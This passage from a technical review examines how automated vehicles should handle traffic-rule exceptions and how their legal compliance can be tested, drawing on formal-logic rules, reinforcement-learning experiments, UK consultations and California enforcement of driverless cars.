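HAVA always puts the written rule first, but not everyone agrees that an automated car should. Prakken's example of a queue in which everyone drives slightly too fast suggests that a car might do better to keep up. A car that keeps to the limit can hold up others, and police may object, as they did with the Google car. The 2025 survey reports that McLachlan and colleagues allow 5 percent above the speed limit (52.5 km/h where the limit is 50) to match how authorities enforce it.

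Maierhofer and colleagues reply that strict compliance need not disturb traffic, because automated vehicles react faster than people. This is a reasonable argument about following distance, since a car that reacts faster needs a shorter gap, but it does not address the disturbance caused by a car that is slower than the traffic behind it. That disturbance is modest when the difference in speed is small. A driver who starts 50 metres behind the automated car and is travelling 5 mph faster has about 22 seconds to notice and slow down.

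The Google car was driving 11 mph below the limit and could legally have driven 10 mph faster, so it is weaker evidence for speeding than it seems. A duty not to impede traffic does not permit anyone to exceed the limit, and lenient enforcement does not change the limit.

Liability is another reason to follow the written rule. According to Prakken, liability for traffic offences in the Netherlands depends largely on whether the driver broke a rule and, in some cases, whether harm resulted. Courts rarely accept exceptional circumstances as an excuse. A manufacturer that programs its cars to speed along with other traffic makes that decision in advance for every car it sells and leaves a record of it in the software, whereas a human driver who does so decides only for one car on one occasion.

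A policy can also learn unlawful customs that its manufacturer did not choose. The HAVA policy with only learned norms began to speed because the drivers in its data did. Any policy trained to imitate people may do the same, so a developer has to filter unlawful driving out of the training data or enforce the speed limit separately.

The case for following local driving customs is much stronger where the law is vague or silent. A car that pulls away from a junction as briskly as the cars around it breaks no rule and is easier for other drivers to predict. Where most drivers ignore a numerical limit, the authorities could change it or publish a tolerance for automated cars. Every manufacturer would then use the same figure, and courts could apply it.

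## Deciding when breaking a rule is justified

People defend other kinds of rule-breaking besides slight speeding in a queue. Some apparent breaches are lawful because the rule has an exception, while others are unlawful but a court may excuse them because they prevented something worse. A developer who wants a policy to depart from a rule has to know which case applies, because that determines who may approve the departure and how to build it in.

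### Written exceptions, necessity and tolerated breaches

Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code bans drivers from crossing a solid white line on their side of the centre, but they don't break the rule if they cross it to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear.

Exceptions for necessity are harder to program. In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms, asked whether automated vehicles should ever depart from road rules. The RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, gave the example of a driver steering onto an empty pavement to avoid a child who has jumped into the road. No clause in the traffic code covers this. A court hearing such a case would have to decide whether the pavement was empty and whether braking would have been enough.

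Tolerated breaches have neither a written exception nor a good excuse. For example, a driver is speeding if they enter a lower speed limit slightly too fast and slow down gently instead of braking hard. Yet in a 2019 poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 75 percent said they would let an automated vehicle do this.

Developers can take written exceptions from the legal text and encode them in a formula. Deciding whether necessity justifies a breach requires comparing harms in a situation that perhaps nobody foresaw. Software could easily allow breaches that are tolerated in practice, but the developer has no authority to grant that tolerance.

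### An exception inside the formula

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, wrote exceptions directly into rules in 2023. They start from the duty to stop at a red light and add a case for an ambulance or other priority vehicle that comes up from behind. With shortened names, the result reads:

G( at junction ∧ red light ⟹ (stop line ahead ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority vehicle behind ∧ crosses stop line) )

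The symbol ∨ means "or". A car that crosses the line on red to let an ambulance through satisfies the formula, so a monitor reports no violation. An auditor can also read the exception.

The formula permits the car to move but does not require it to. If the car stays behind the line with the ambulance waiting, the part before the "or" is true, so the whole formula is satisfied. Manas and Paschke still describe this as a rule violation, because the car must give way. To detect the violation, they would need a second formula, such as one that requires the car to clear the way within a few seconds once an ambulance is behind it and the junction is free.

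The conditions for the exception are also incomplete. Manas and Paschke leave out the blue light and siren for brevity, so an ambulance returning to its garage would also justify running a red light. No predicate checks for cross traffic. "Ahead" means in the same lane and at most one metre away, and they define "behind" similarly. If the same metre applies, an ambulance five metres back does not trigger the exception.

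Section 35(5a) of the German StVO, one of the provisions cited, exempts the rescue vehicles themselves. Section 38 requires other drivers to clear the way but does not mention red lights. The formula therefore contains a decision about whether the duty to clear the way prevails over the duty to stop at a red light, although it looks like a copy of a written exception.

Manas and Paschke tested this exception and one other, which requires a car to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing even when its light is green. For each, they used one CommonRoad scenario in which the car behaved correctly and a copy in which they changed the car's path. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, so they suggest running the check only in certain situations, such as when a priority vehicle is present. They also assumed the system always recognizes exceptional situations correctly, which they acknowledge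 may not hold on the road.

### A higher-ranked rule

A rulebook ranks traffic rules by priority, so it can allow a car to cross on red to clear the way for an ambulance without any change to the red-light rule. If clearing the way ranks above stopping at red, a car that stays put violates the more important rule, so the planner has to move it. The planner also keeps the lesser violation small, because rolling three metres over the line is better than rolling ten. A monitor still records that the car crossed on red, and someone can review the decision later.

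However, a ranking applies in every scene, which can be too broad. According to the Law Commissions, Singapore's 2019 guidelines for automated vehicles rank safety first and traffic flow second, and give the example of crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car. A planner that always puts traffic flow above white lines would also cross them to overtake a queue at a red light. To prevent this, someone has to define when a car is "blocked" and when it is waiting, which reintroduces an exception clause inside a predicate.

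### Relaxing a rule near an obstacle

The remaining approach uses a detector to recognize exceptional situations and lowers the penalty for breaking the rule in them. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a car whose lane is blocked and bordered by a solid line. Its source for the German exception is a website about driving licences, not the StVO or a court decision.

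The reward adds up the following terms at each step, where l is the distance driven in that step:

r = r_finish + r_speed · l + ρ₁ · c_col · r_collision + ρ₁ · ρ₂ · l · (c_lane · r_lane + r_road)

- r_finish is 60 if the car reaches the end of the route in its own lane, 10 if it gets that far but is outside its lane, and 0 otherwise.
- r_speed is −1 below 10 km/h or above 50 km/h, and 0 otherwise.
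- r_collision, r_lane and r_road are each −1 if the planned trajectory breaks the rule at any point, and 0 if it does not. The rules are to avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road, written in LTL as formulas such as G(in lane).
- c_col and c_lane are scaling factors.
- ρ₁ and ρ₂ are coefficients for the two levels of the rulebook. Both are normally 1. Near an obstacle, ρ₂ drops to 0.1.

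*Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Qin, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives two details needed to calculate the penalties. The factor c_lane is the car's current sideways distance from the middle of its lane, in metres. The lower coefficient applies when the planned trajectory starts or ends within 10 metres of the obstacle, measured along the road.

Lanes in the test are 3.5 metres wide, so a car in the middle of the oncoming lane has c_lane = 3.5. The penalty for driving there for 20 metres is normally 20 × 3.5 = 70 points, more than the 60 points for finishing. With the lower coefficient the penalty is 7 points, so the whole manoeuvre earns 53 points instead of losing 10.

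| 20 metres driven | Normal penalty | Penalty near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| In the oncoming lane | 70 | 7 |
| Off the road, equally far from the lane's middle | 90 | 9 |

The second row shows a flaw in the coefficient, which relaxes the rule against leaving the road along with the lane rule. Near an obstacle, the penalty for driving off the road is therefore only two points larger than the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane. An exception that lets a car cross a solid line does not also let it drive along the pavement. Despite the rulebook, the reward is still a weighted sum.

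### What the policies learned

Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, using 800 for training and 200 for evaluation. In each, a randomly chosen object or vehicle blocks the lane somewhere along an 80-metre route. The policy's input is a small image from a camera above the road. Training lasted 40,000 steps, the first 3,000 without obstacles so that the policy could learn ordinary driving.

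The study compared two learning algorithms. Rainbow estimates the value of each action directly from experience. DreamerV3 also learns a model of how the scene changes and trains on that model's predictions. The policies either issued acceleration and steering commands at every step or chose a sideways offset, from which a program computed a smooth trajectory.

| Algorithm | Output of the policy | Fixed penalties | Penalties relaxed near the obstacle |
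|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Acceleration and steering | Almost never finished | Almost never finished |
| DreamerV3 | Acceleration and steering | Almost never finished | Almost never finished |
| DreamerV3 | Trajectory | Often finished | Finished most often |

The relaxed reward therefore helped only policies that chose trajectories, plausibly because these policies get around the obstacle by chance more often early in training. A single trajectory moves the car a full lane sideways, while a policy that steers step by step needs a long run of suitable commands. The experiment never tested Rainbow with trajectories, so it does not support the paper's claim that the method works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

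Qin reports a success rate of more than 70 percent late in training for the best combination. Its advantage over trajectories with fixed penalties is less certain, because each point on the evaluation curves averages 20 runs. At a success rate of 70 percent, chance alone typically shifts such an average by about 10 percentage points. However, the relaxed version stayed ahead over many evaluations, which is better evidence than any single point.

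In most failures, the car moved out and began to pass the obstacle, but steered back into its lane too early and hit it. In other runs, the car changed lanes too late, or left the road and struck something beside it, such as a street light. Qin suggests that the variety of obstacles made it hard for the policy to time its manoeuvres. The reward may also contribute, because it penalizes every metre in the oncoming lane, and the penalty rises tenfold once the relaxed zone ends. The low penalty for leaving the road could explain some of the roadside crashes. Neither the paper nor the thesis tests these explanations.

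### Who recognized the exception

The simulator's record of the obstacle's position, known as ground truth, triggered the lower penalty. Bogdoll and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose replacing the record with a separate module. During evaluation, the policy had only the camera image and no rulebook, so it had learned to recognize an object in its lane. But it had not learned when the law allows a car to cross the line, because every scenario after the first 3,000 steps had an obstacle that justified crossing.

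A policy trained this way might treat the last car in a queue at a red light as another obstacle and drive round it. The trajectory version could not wait, because all its trajectories had a target speed of 10 m/s. It had to pass the obstacle or crash, so the experiment did not test whether it would choose a lawful alternative.

The trigger also omits a condition that a written exception may contain. Rule 129, for example, requires the road to be clear. At 25 km/h, a typical speed in these tests, a car takes 2.9 seconds to travel 20 metres in the oncoming lane. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in that time, so the driver needs at least 60 metres of clear road, plus a margin. Bogdoll and colleagues' reward penalizes colliding with an oncoming car but not forcing it to brake.

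A real detector would sometimes be wrong. If it misses a broken-down car, the full penalty applies, and a policy that can stop will wait behind the obstacle. If it mistakes a queue for an obstacle, the penalty for 20 metres in the oncoming lane drops from 70 to 7 points, and overtaking the queue becomes worthwhile. Training should therefore include queues, buses at stops and cars waiting to turn, with the full penalty in place. A safety layer could also recheck the conditions during driving and prevent the car from entering the oncoming lane if any condition fails.

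### The UK's three questions

In their 2018 consultation, the Law Commissions asked about mounting the pavement, speeding and edging through pedestrians. They published an analysis of the responses in June 2019.

| Should an automated vehicle ever … | Responses | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 56% |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 52% |
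| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 37% |
| exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | about half |
| edge through pedestrians, with some chance of injuring one who does not move? | 125 | about a quarter |

The percentages come from companies, charities, public bodies and individuals who chose to reply, so they do not measure public opinion. The RAC poll has a larger sample, but only of motorists. It found 85 percent support for exceeding the limit "in the interests of safety", and that wording matters because it presupposes that speeding would be safer.

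### The case for flexibility

Most supporters of letting automated vehicles mount the pavement argued that the vehicles should have the same options as human drivers. One respondent called it immoral to ban the manoeuvre if the ban led to avoidable harm. The law firm Stewarts Law thought that without this option, automated vehicles would struggle to share the road with emergency vehicles.

The case for mounting the kerb is stronger when a car is making room for an ambulance than when it is avoiding a collision. A car making room for an ambulance can move slowly, and a bus industry association suggested a limit of about 5 km/h. At that speed, the car can stop almost at once if someone steps out. A swerve to avoid a collision happens at full speed, and in town it is rarely better than braking. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 11 metres, but it needs 12 metres to move two metres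 sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s². At 40 mph, swerving takes 16 metres and stopping takes 20, but pedestrians are no less likely to be on the pavement.

The infrastructure company Amey gave an example where speeding might be necessary. A car is overtaking a lorry that travels at 56 mph on a two-lane motorway, and a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the overtaking lane. Suppose the car is doing 70 mph, the legal limit, and has to gain another 20 metres on the moving lorry before it can return to its lane. At a steady 70 mph, it travels 100 metres before it can return. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² to 79 mph, the threshold in the UK's police enforcement guidelines (10 percent plus 2 mph), it needs 79 metres. On a dry road it can stop in 61 metres, so speeding has no advantage over braking. On a wet road, with half the braking force, it needs 122 metres to stop. Speeding would then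 prevent a crash if the broken-down lorry was between 79 and 100 metres away when the car first detected it. Speeding is necessary only in this narrow range, and a car that detected obstacles from further away or started to overtake later would avoid the situation.

Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, defended edging with game theory. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop, they can step in front of it every time, and it will never get through a crowd. The car therefore needs a "credible threat". But Fox said the threat can be anything pedestrians want to avoid, not only a collision. Other respondents proposed increasingly loud warning sounds or a spray of water. A car may therefore need some way to discourage people from blocking it, but Fox's argument doesn't show that it needs to put them at risk of injury.

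### The case for strict obedience

The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a road-safety charity, made the fullest case against programmed speeding. It argued that designers should keep cars out of situations that call for speeding. It also rejected the idea that enforcement guidelines permit speeding. Police tolerate slight speeding because measuring devices are imprecise and because they concentrate on serious offenders. The Crown Prosecution Service took the same view of tolerances.

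A simple rule that no automated vehicle drives onto the pavement at speed also makes these vehicles more predictable to pedestrians, who cannot see what the software will do. Transport Systems Catapult, a UK technology centre, wanted a ban on swerving onto the pavement partly to reassure pedestrians. Every exception makes such a rule less reliable, even for people who never see the emergency that justified it. Several respondents pointed out that blind and deaf pedestrians would have the most trouble reacting.

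Strict obedience also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. A human driver who mounts the kerb to avoid a child decides in a second and may later rely on necessity as a defence, but a manufacturer has months to consider alternatives. PACTS found it hard to see how a manufacturer that had deliberately programmed a car to break the law could escape liability for a collision.

The most serious objection is that a manufacturer would be exempting its own customers from rules at the risk of other people, such as pedestrians, who have no say in the decision. Transport Systems Catapult expected any speed tolerance to become the new limit, as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive. Fox reported informal conversations with a car maker that had an assertive brand and was interested in programming its cars to behave assertively towards other road users.

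These objections are stronger for learned policies. In a reward like Bogdoll and colleagues', an exception is a smaller penalty for breaking a rule, and nobody can list in advance the scenes in which the policy will break it. A written condition that a safety layer checks before the car crosses a line avoids this problem. Regulators can read it, and the car can record which condition it relied on. Transport for West Midlands, a regional transport authority, proposed something similar for cars that mount the pavement to avoid a collision. It wanted a legally defined set of circumstances in which this would be allowed, and suggested that every instance be reportable and open to investigation by an independent third party.

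A car that strictly obeys traffic law can still use written exceptions, because using them is legal. Strict obedience is also a good default for breaches the public tolerates, since lawmakers can make them written exceptions if they agree. It is least convincing in cases of necessity, where following the rule leads to an injury that a small, low-risk breach would have prevented. These cases justify narrow, published exceptions, but not general permission for the software to weigh harms.

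### What the UK later decided

In 2019, the Law Commissions did not answer the three questions with a simple yes or no. They concluded that no digital highway code could set precise rules for every situation, and suggested a forum where developers and regulators would discuss how road rules apply to automated vehicles. The forum would also help the public understand when a car may cross white lines or mount the pavement. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Summary of Law Commission recommendations*, their final report in 2022 recommended such a forum to advise the government on developing road rules.

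Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally before the government can authorize it. The UK Government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposes ten safety principles for judging this. The first is that vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. This principle mentions no exceptions beyond those already in the rules. Another is that a vehicle should seek to minimize potential harm when safety risks occur, and one more covers safe interaction with the emergency services.

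The draft does not rank these principles. If a car can make room for an ambulance only by mounting the kerb, the principle on traffic law counts against this, but the one on emergency services may support it. The draft is clearer about learning exceptions from human drivers. Any human data used to judge whether a vehicle drives safely should sufficiently represent drivers who follow traffic rules, so a developer could not defend a breach by showing that most people commit it. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027 (BIBA, 2026).

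## Testing compliance and what it costs

The UK's draft principles say that automated vehicles should follow traffic law, but someone still has to judge whether a particular vehicle does. Developers usually answer with a compliance rate. Five steps help to find out what such a rate is worth:

1. Compare the tested rules, including their numbers, with the law.
2. For each rule, find out how often it applied and how often the vehicle then obeyed it.
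3. Ask who wrote the checker and whether the developer also used it in training.
4. Ask whether the vehicle actually drove, and whether the traffic around it could react.
5. Compare the vehicle's progress with and without the rules in the same scenes.

The rate also needs a baseline, and the obvious one is human driving.

### How human drivers score

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their monitor on more than 2,500 vehicles from the highD motorway recordings.

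| Formalized rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limit | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| No stopping; no reversing or turning; emergency lane | 100% each |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3 percent, and 63.4 percent of vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most 1.9 percent broke more than one. The vehicles that tailgated were therefore almost all different from those that sped.

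It is unclear whether these figures reflect poor driving or overly strict formulas. The safe-distance rule requires only 11.1 metres between two cars at 108 km/h, and a driver who keeps less than that is hard to excuse. But the same formula requires much more when the car behind is faster. A car at 35 m/s behind a lorry at 24 m/s needs a gap of 44 metres, so a driver who pulls out to overtake from 40 metres back breaks the rule. The formulas also begin with "always", so one brief violation fails the whole recording, and they allow no tolerance, so a truck doing 81 km/h counts as speeding.

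The published totals don't distinguish a driver who tailgated throughout from one who came a metre too close before changing lanes. Figures for how far each vehicle fell short of the required distance, and for how long, would largely show how serious the violations were. Without those figures, "better than human drivers" is a weak claim under these formulas, because a policy could break a rule on every second drive and still meet that standard.

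A fair comparison with the recorded drivers also requires drives of equal length, because the chance of breaking a rule grows with driving time. Each recording lasted only several seconds. A policy with a 10 percent chance of breaking a rule in any ten seconds has a 47 percent chance of doing so within a minute.

### Rules that never applied

The table shows perfect scores for three rules because the recordings contained no situation that tested those rules. The emergency-lane rule applies only "if the vehicle is in congestion or slow-moving traffic". The recordings contained neither, so the formula was true whatever the drivers did, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. The bans on stopping and reversing applied the whole time, but nobody had a reason to stop or reverse. The scores show that the monitor raised no false alarms, but they are no evidence that the same drivers would clear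 a path for an ambulance in a traffic jam.

Counting scenes where a rule doesn't apply can hide a complete failure to follow it. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting to cross in 20 of 1,000 test scenes and the car never gives way. It still passes 98 percent of the scenes, because the rule doesn't apply in the other 980. Dagda and colleagues also score each rule on only the images where it applies. This showed that their imitating policy never gave way, despite an overall pass rate of 92.9 percent. To test a ban, the tester has to create a situation that gives the car a reason to break it, such as a missed motorway exit for the rule against reversing.

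The measured compliance rate also depends on the unit of counting. At ten steps per second, a car that waits at a red light for 30 seconds adds 300 compliant steps, while a car that runs the light may add only one or two violating steps. Counting each encounter with a red light once gives both cars equal weight.

A policy can also influence how often a rule applies. If it never overtakes, the rules on overtaking will seldom apply, so every compliance rate should be reported with the number of cases in which the rule applied.

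### What zero violations show

Suppose a vehicle breaks a rule with probability p in each of n independent tests. The probability that it completes all n without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a violation, a tester can therefore rule out violation rates above 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

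| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 (collisions in *SanDRA*, per traffic level) | about 10% |
| 49 (recorded ship encounters) | about 6% |
| 600 (constructed ship encounters) | 0.5% |
| 2,000 (collisions with Kochdumper and colleagues' shield) | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a large fleet meets 10,000 red lights a day and runs half a percent of them, it commits about 50 violations a day. A car with that violation rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping at all 600 red lights in a test.

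Repeating the same tests doesn't tighten the bound much. Krasowski and Althoff trained ten versions of their masked policy and tested each on the same 600 encounters, so the 6,000 runs still leave out any rare kind of encounter that isn't among the 600. The bound also holds only for encounters like those tested. One program generated all the constructed encounters, and the recorded ones come from a single month off the US coast.

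The researchers' proof replaces the statistical bound for the formalized collision rules as long as its assumptions hold. Testers should then measure how often the assumptions fail. If 2 percent of encounters involved a third ship, the proof would not cover them, and that share is four times the 0.5 percent upper bound on the violation rate that 600 tests without a violation would give. The proof does not cover the emergency controller, so tests are the only evidence of its reliability. Only encounters that turned into emergencies tested it, and with fewer than 600 of those, the upper bound on its failure rate is higher than 0.5 percent.

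### Who checked

Dagda and colleagues scored their policies with the same checks that supplied the reward. Training raises the score by any available means, including exploiting gaps between the checks and the law. Because their give-way check is lenient, a policy could learn to brake lightly and drive on over the crossing, and testing with the same check would never reveal this.

Testing a safety layer has a similar problem, because the same formulas define both the ship's action mask and what counts as a violation. Finding zero violations therefore shows only that the software works as designed.

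A second checker, written from the legal text by people who have not seen the first one, would test compliance better. In simulation, it should use the simulator's record of the scene so it doesn't repeat the vision model's mistakes. Where the two checkers disagree, a lawyer can look at the scene.

Such disagreements are likely, because small choices in a formula can change the result. Chang and colleagues tested this with the pairs of driving videos that Helou and colleagues had shown to human judges. Requiring only the car's centre, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road changed which video ranked higher in 69 pairs, about 4 percent of the dataset. Changing how the rulebook classifies a nearby vehicle as in front or to the side altered the ranking in only 23 pairs, but the rule that determined the ranking changed 251 times. Two checkers can therefore rank the same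 drive higher because of different rules, which could lead an engineer to fix different faults depending on the checker used.

### Still images, recordings and traffic that reacts

Dagda and colleagues' offline test is an example of open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the policy controls the car, so its mistakes affect where the car is at the next step. Suppose a policy keeps the car pointed one degree too far to the left at 50 km/h. The car drifts 24 centimetres in a second and 1.2 metres in five seconds, which can put it across the lane marking. In an offline test, the next image is again from the expert driver's position, so the error never builds up. The policy is also never tested on the view from the wrong lane, where it may perform even worse.

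In tests with recorded traffic, the policy controls its own car, but the other vehicles can't react to it. If the policy pulls out at 30 m/s, ten metres ahead of a recorded car doing 35 m/s, that car hits it two seconds later. Researchers often exclude such crashes as not the policy's fault, as Krasowski and colleagues did in their lane-changing study, which means deciding who was to blame.

Replay also hides some violations completely. A give-way rule may forbid making another driver brake, but a recorded car never brakes for the ego vehicle. If the policy takes the recorded car's right of way and narrowly avoids a collision, a monitor that checks for braking detects no violation.

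Simulated traffic that reacts can yield too readily. In Sisask and colleagues' self-play experiment, vehicles with priority often gave way to the car that should have waited. A policy that ignores stop lines would do well in such traffic, so a useful test includes some drivers who insist on their right of way and some who break the rules themselves.

### Which results can be compared

The table puts several of the main studies side by side.

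| Study | Rules | Formalism | Method | Setting | Compliance | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 8 motorway rules | MTL | human drivers | highD recordings | 36.6% of vehicles obeyed all | not applicable |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 motorway rules | STL | trained critic in a planner | 100 highD scenarios | no rate | no rate |
| Dagda and colleagues | 3 Highway Code checks | first-order logic | reward | about 3,600 CARLA images, offline | 97.6% pass rate | no driving |
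| Zhang and colleagues | collisions, leaving the track, crossing lanes | LTL | learned penalty weight, budget 0.1 | driving in CARLA | average cost 0.08 | 23.6% of route completed |
| *SanDRA* | 3 motorway rules | MTL converted to LTL | check on a language model's decisions | highway-env, 30 runs per traffic level | 20 to 21 of 30 steps | 70 to 86 m travelled |
| Krasowski and Althoff, reward only | collision rules at sea | MTL, for counting violations only | reward | 600 constructed encounters | 2.24 violations per run | 90.7% reached the goal |
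| Krasowski and Althoff, mask | collision rules at sea | MTL | reward and action mask | 600 constructed encounters | 0 violations | 86.3% reached the goal |

Only the two ship rows can be compared directly, because they use the same scenes, rules and counting method. With the mask, fewer runs arrived, and the average run lasted about a fifth longer, at 647 seconds compared with 544.

Even this comparison puts the masked policy at a disadvantage, because it counts runs that reach the goal by breaking the rules as successes. A better measure would be the share of runs that reach the goal without any violation, which is 86.3 percent for the masked policy. Krasowski and Althoff don't report this share for the other policy, but it would be lower if more than about one in twenty of that policy's arrivals involved a violation. That is very likely, since the policy averaged 2.24 violations per run.

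Comparisons within the other studies are also useful, such as Dagda and colleagues' pass rates before and after refinement. Comparisons between studies are mostly unreliable. *SanDRA* and the human baseline share three rules, but *SanDRA* reports the percentage of steps that comply, while the baseline reports the percentage of whole recordings that do. A car that breaks a rule in every third step of every drive would score 67 percent by the first method and zero by the second. Huang and colleagues' planner can't be ranked against the others because their study reports no rate of compliance or arrival.

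A combined score, such as CARLA's product of route completion and infraction factor, can also hide a loss of route completion caused by compliance. In *PlanRL* (2026), adding a rule component to a learned policy raised the infraction factor from 81 to 87 percent, where higher is better, but cut route completion from 99 to 93 percent. The driving score rose only from 80 to 81. With Roach, another learned policy, a rule component also improved the infraction factor by six points but reduced route completion by only one point. The loss evidently depends on the policy as well as the rules.

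### ScenicRules, an attempt at a common test

Chang and colleagues built *ScenicRules* to test different driving systems on the same scenes and ranked rules. It has 19 objectives in seven groups, ranging from avoiding pedestrians to braking smoothly. A developer can change the order of the groups without ranking every pair of rules.

The benchmark contains 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. The researchers chose the common scenarios from 4,848 combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so that every combination they left out differs from a chosen one in at most two features. The near-accidents come from collision reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model turned summaries of the reports into simulation programs, which typically needed minor corrections by hand.

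Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to a drive's error value, where m is the number of lower-ranked rules. In a strict ranking of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more than breaking the other three together. The error value depends on which rules a car broke but not how badly, so a light scrape counts as much as a crash at full speed. Separate violation scores measure severity.

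With its default order, the rulebook agreed with the human judges on 80.9 percent of video pairs. Helou and colleagues' earlier rulebook reached 78.4 percent in the same comparison, and their median participant reached about 84 percent.

Chang and colleagues then tested a hand-written planner and a policy trained with PPO. A search program called a falsifier chose 30 variants of each scenario, using the earlier results to look for failures. The table gives the share of variants in which the car broke at least one rule.

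| Scenarios | Hand-written planner | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% |

The falsifier searched for scenarios that cause failures, so these figures don't measure violation rates in ordinary traffic. They also include lapses in comfort and lane centring. The ranking is more informative. The planner did better in common scenes and the PPO policy did better in near-accidents, where its average error value was also about half the planner's or less. A developer who ran only one set could have judged either system better, depending on the set. This comparison is also inexact, because the falsifier adapts its search to each system.

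*ScenicRules* has a large gap as a test of lawful driving. It covers the speed limit and the correct side of the road, but none of its objectives deals with traffic lights, signs or priority at junctions, so a car that runs a red light without coming near anyone can get a perfect score.

### How authorities judge driverless cars

Police and regulators judge driverless cars on public roads by the law itself. Since 1 July 2026, California police who see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as potentially dangerous. A notice carries no fine, according to the trade site Wheelfront. The Washington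 Times (2026) reports that the DMV investigates, decides what the company has to fix, and can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit if it fails to do so.

The DMV used the same power over permits in November to ban Waymo from driving on freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the company's robotaxis had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, and it also cited the incident at the police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway service in California that year.

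Official records cover real traffic and come from an independent checker, unlike most experiments, but they seldom include how often a rule applied. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) relays figures from San Francisco. All the tickets were for illegal parking. Waymo received 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 between January and mid-July 2026, so the daily number rose from about 11 to 21. Without the number of stops the cars made, nobody can tell whether they parked illegally at a higher rate or there were more of them. Notices have the same gap, and they also depend on an officer seeing the violation.

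A limited search found no 2026 reports from driverless-car operators that they use temporal-logic rules to train or check their policies. Companies may do so without reporting it. The clearest industry account is still the 2019 paper by Censi and colleagues, whose cars at nuTonomy used about 15 ranked rules.

Notices could also help test formalized rules. A manufacturer could run its monitor on the recording of the drive that led to each one. If the monitor finds no violation where an officer reported one, a formula is wrong, a rule is missing, the sensor data was wrong, or the officer was mistaken. The construction closures would be a good place to start, since a monitor with no rule about closed lanes would have found no violation by any of the three cars.
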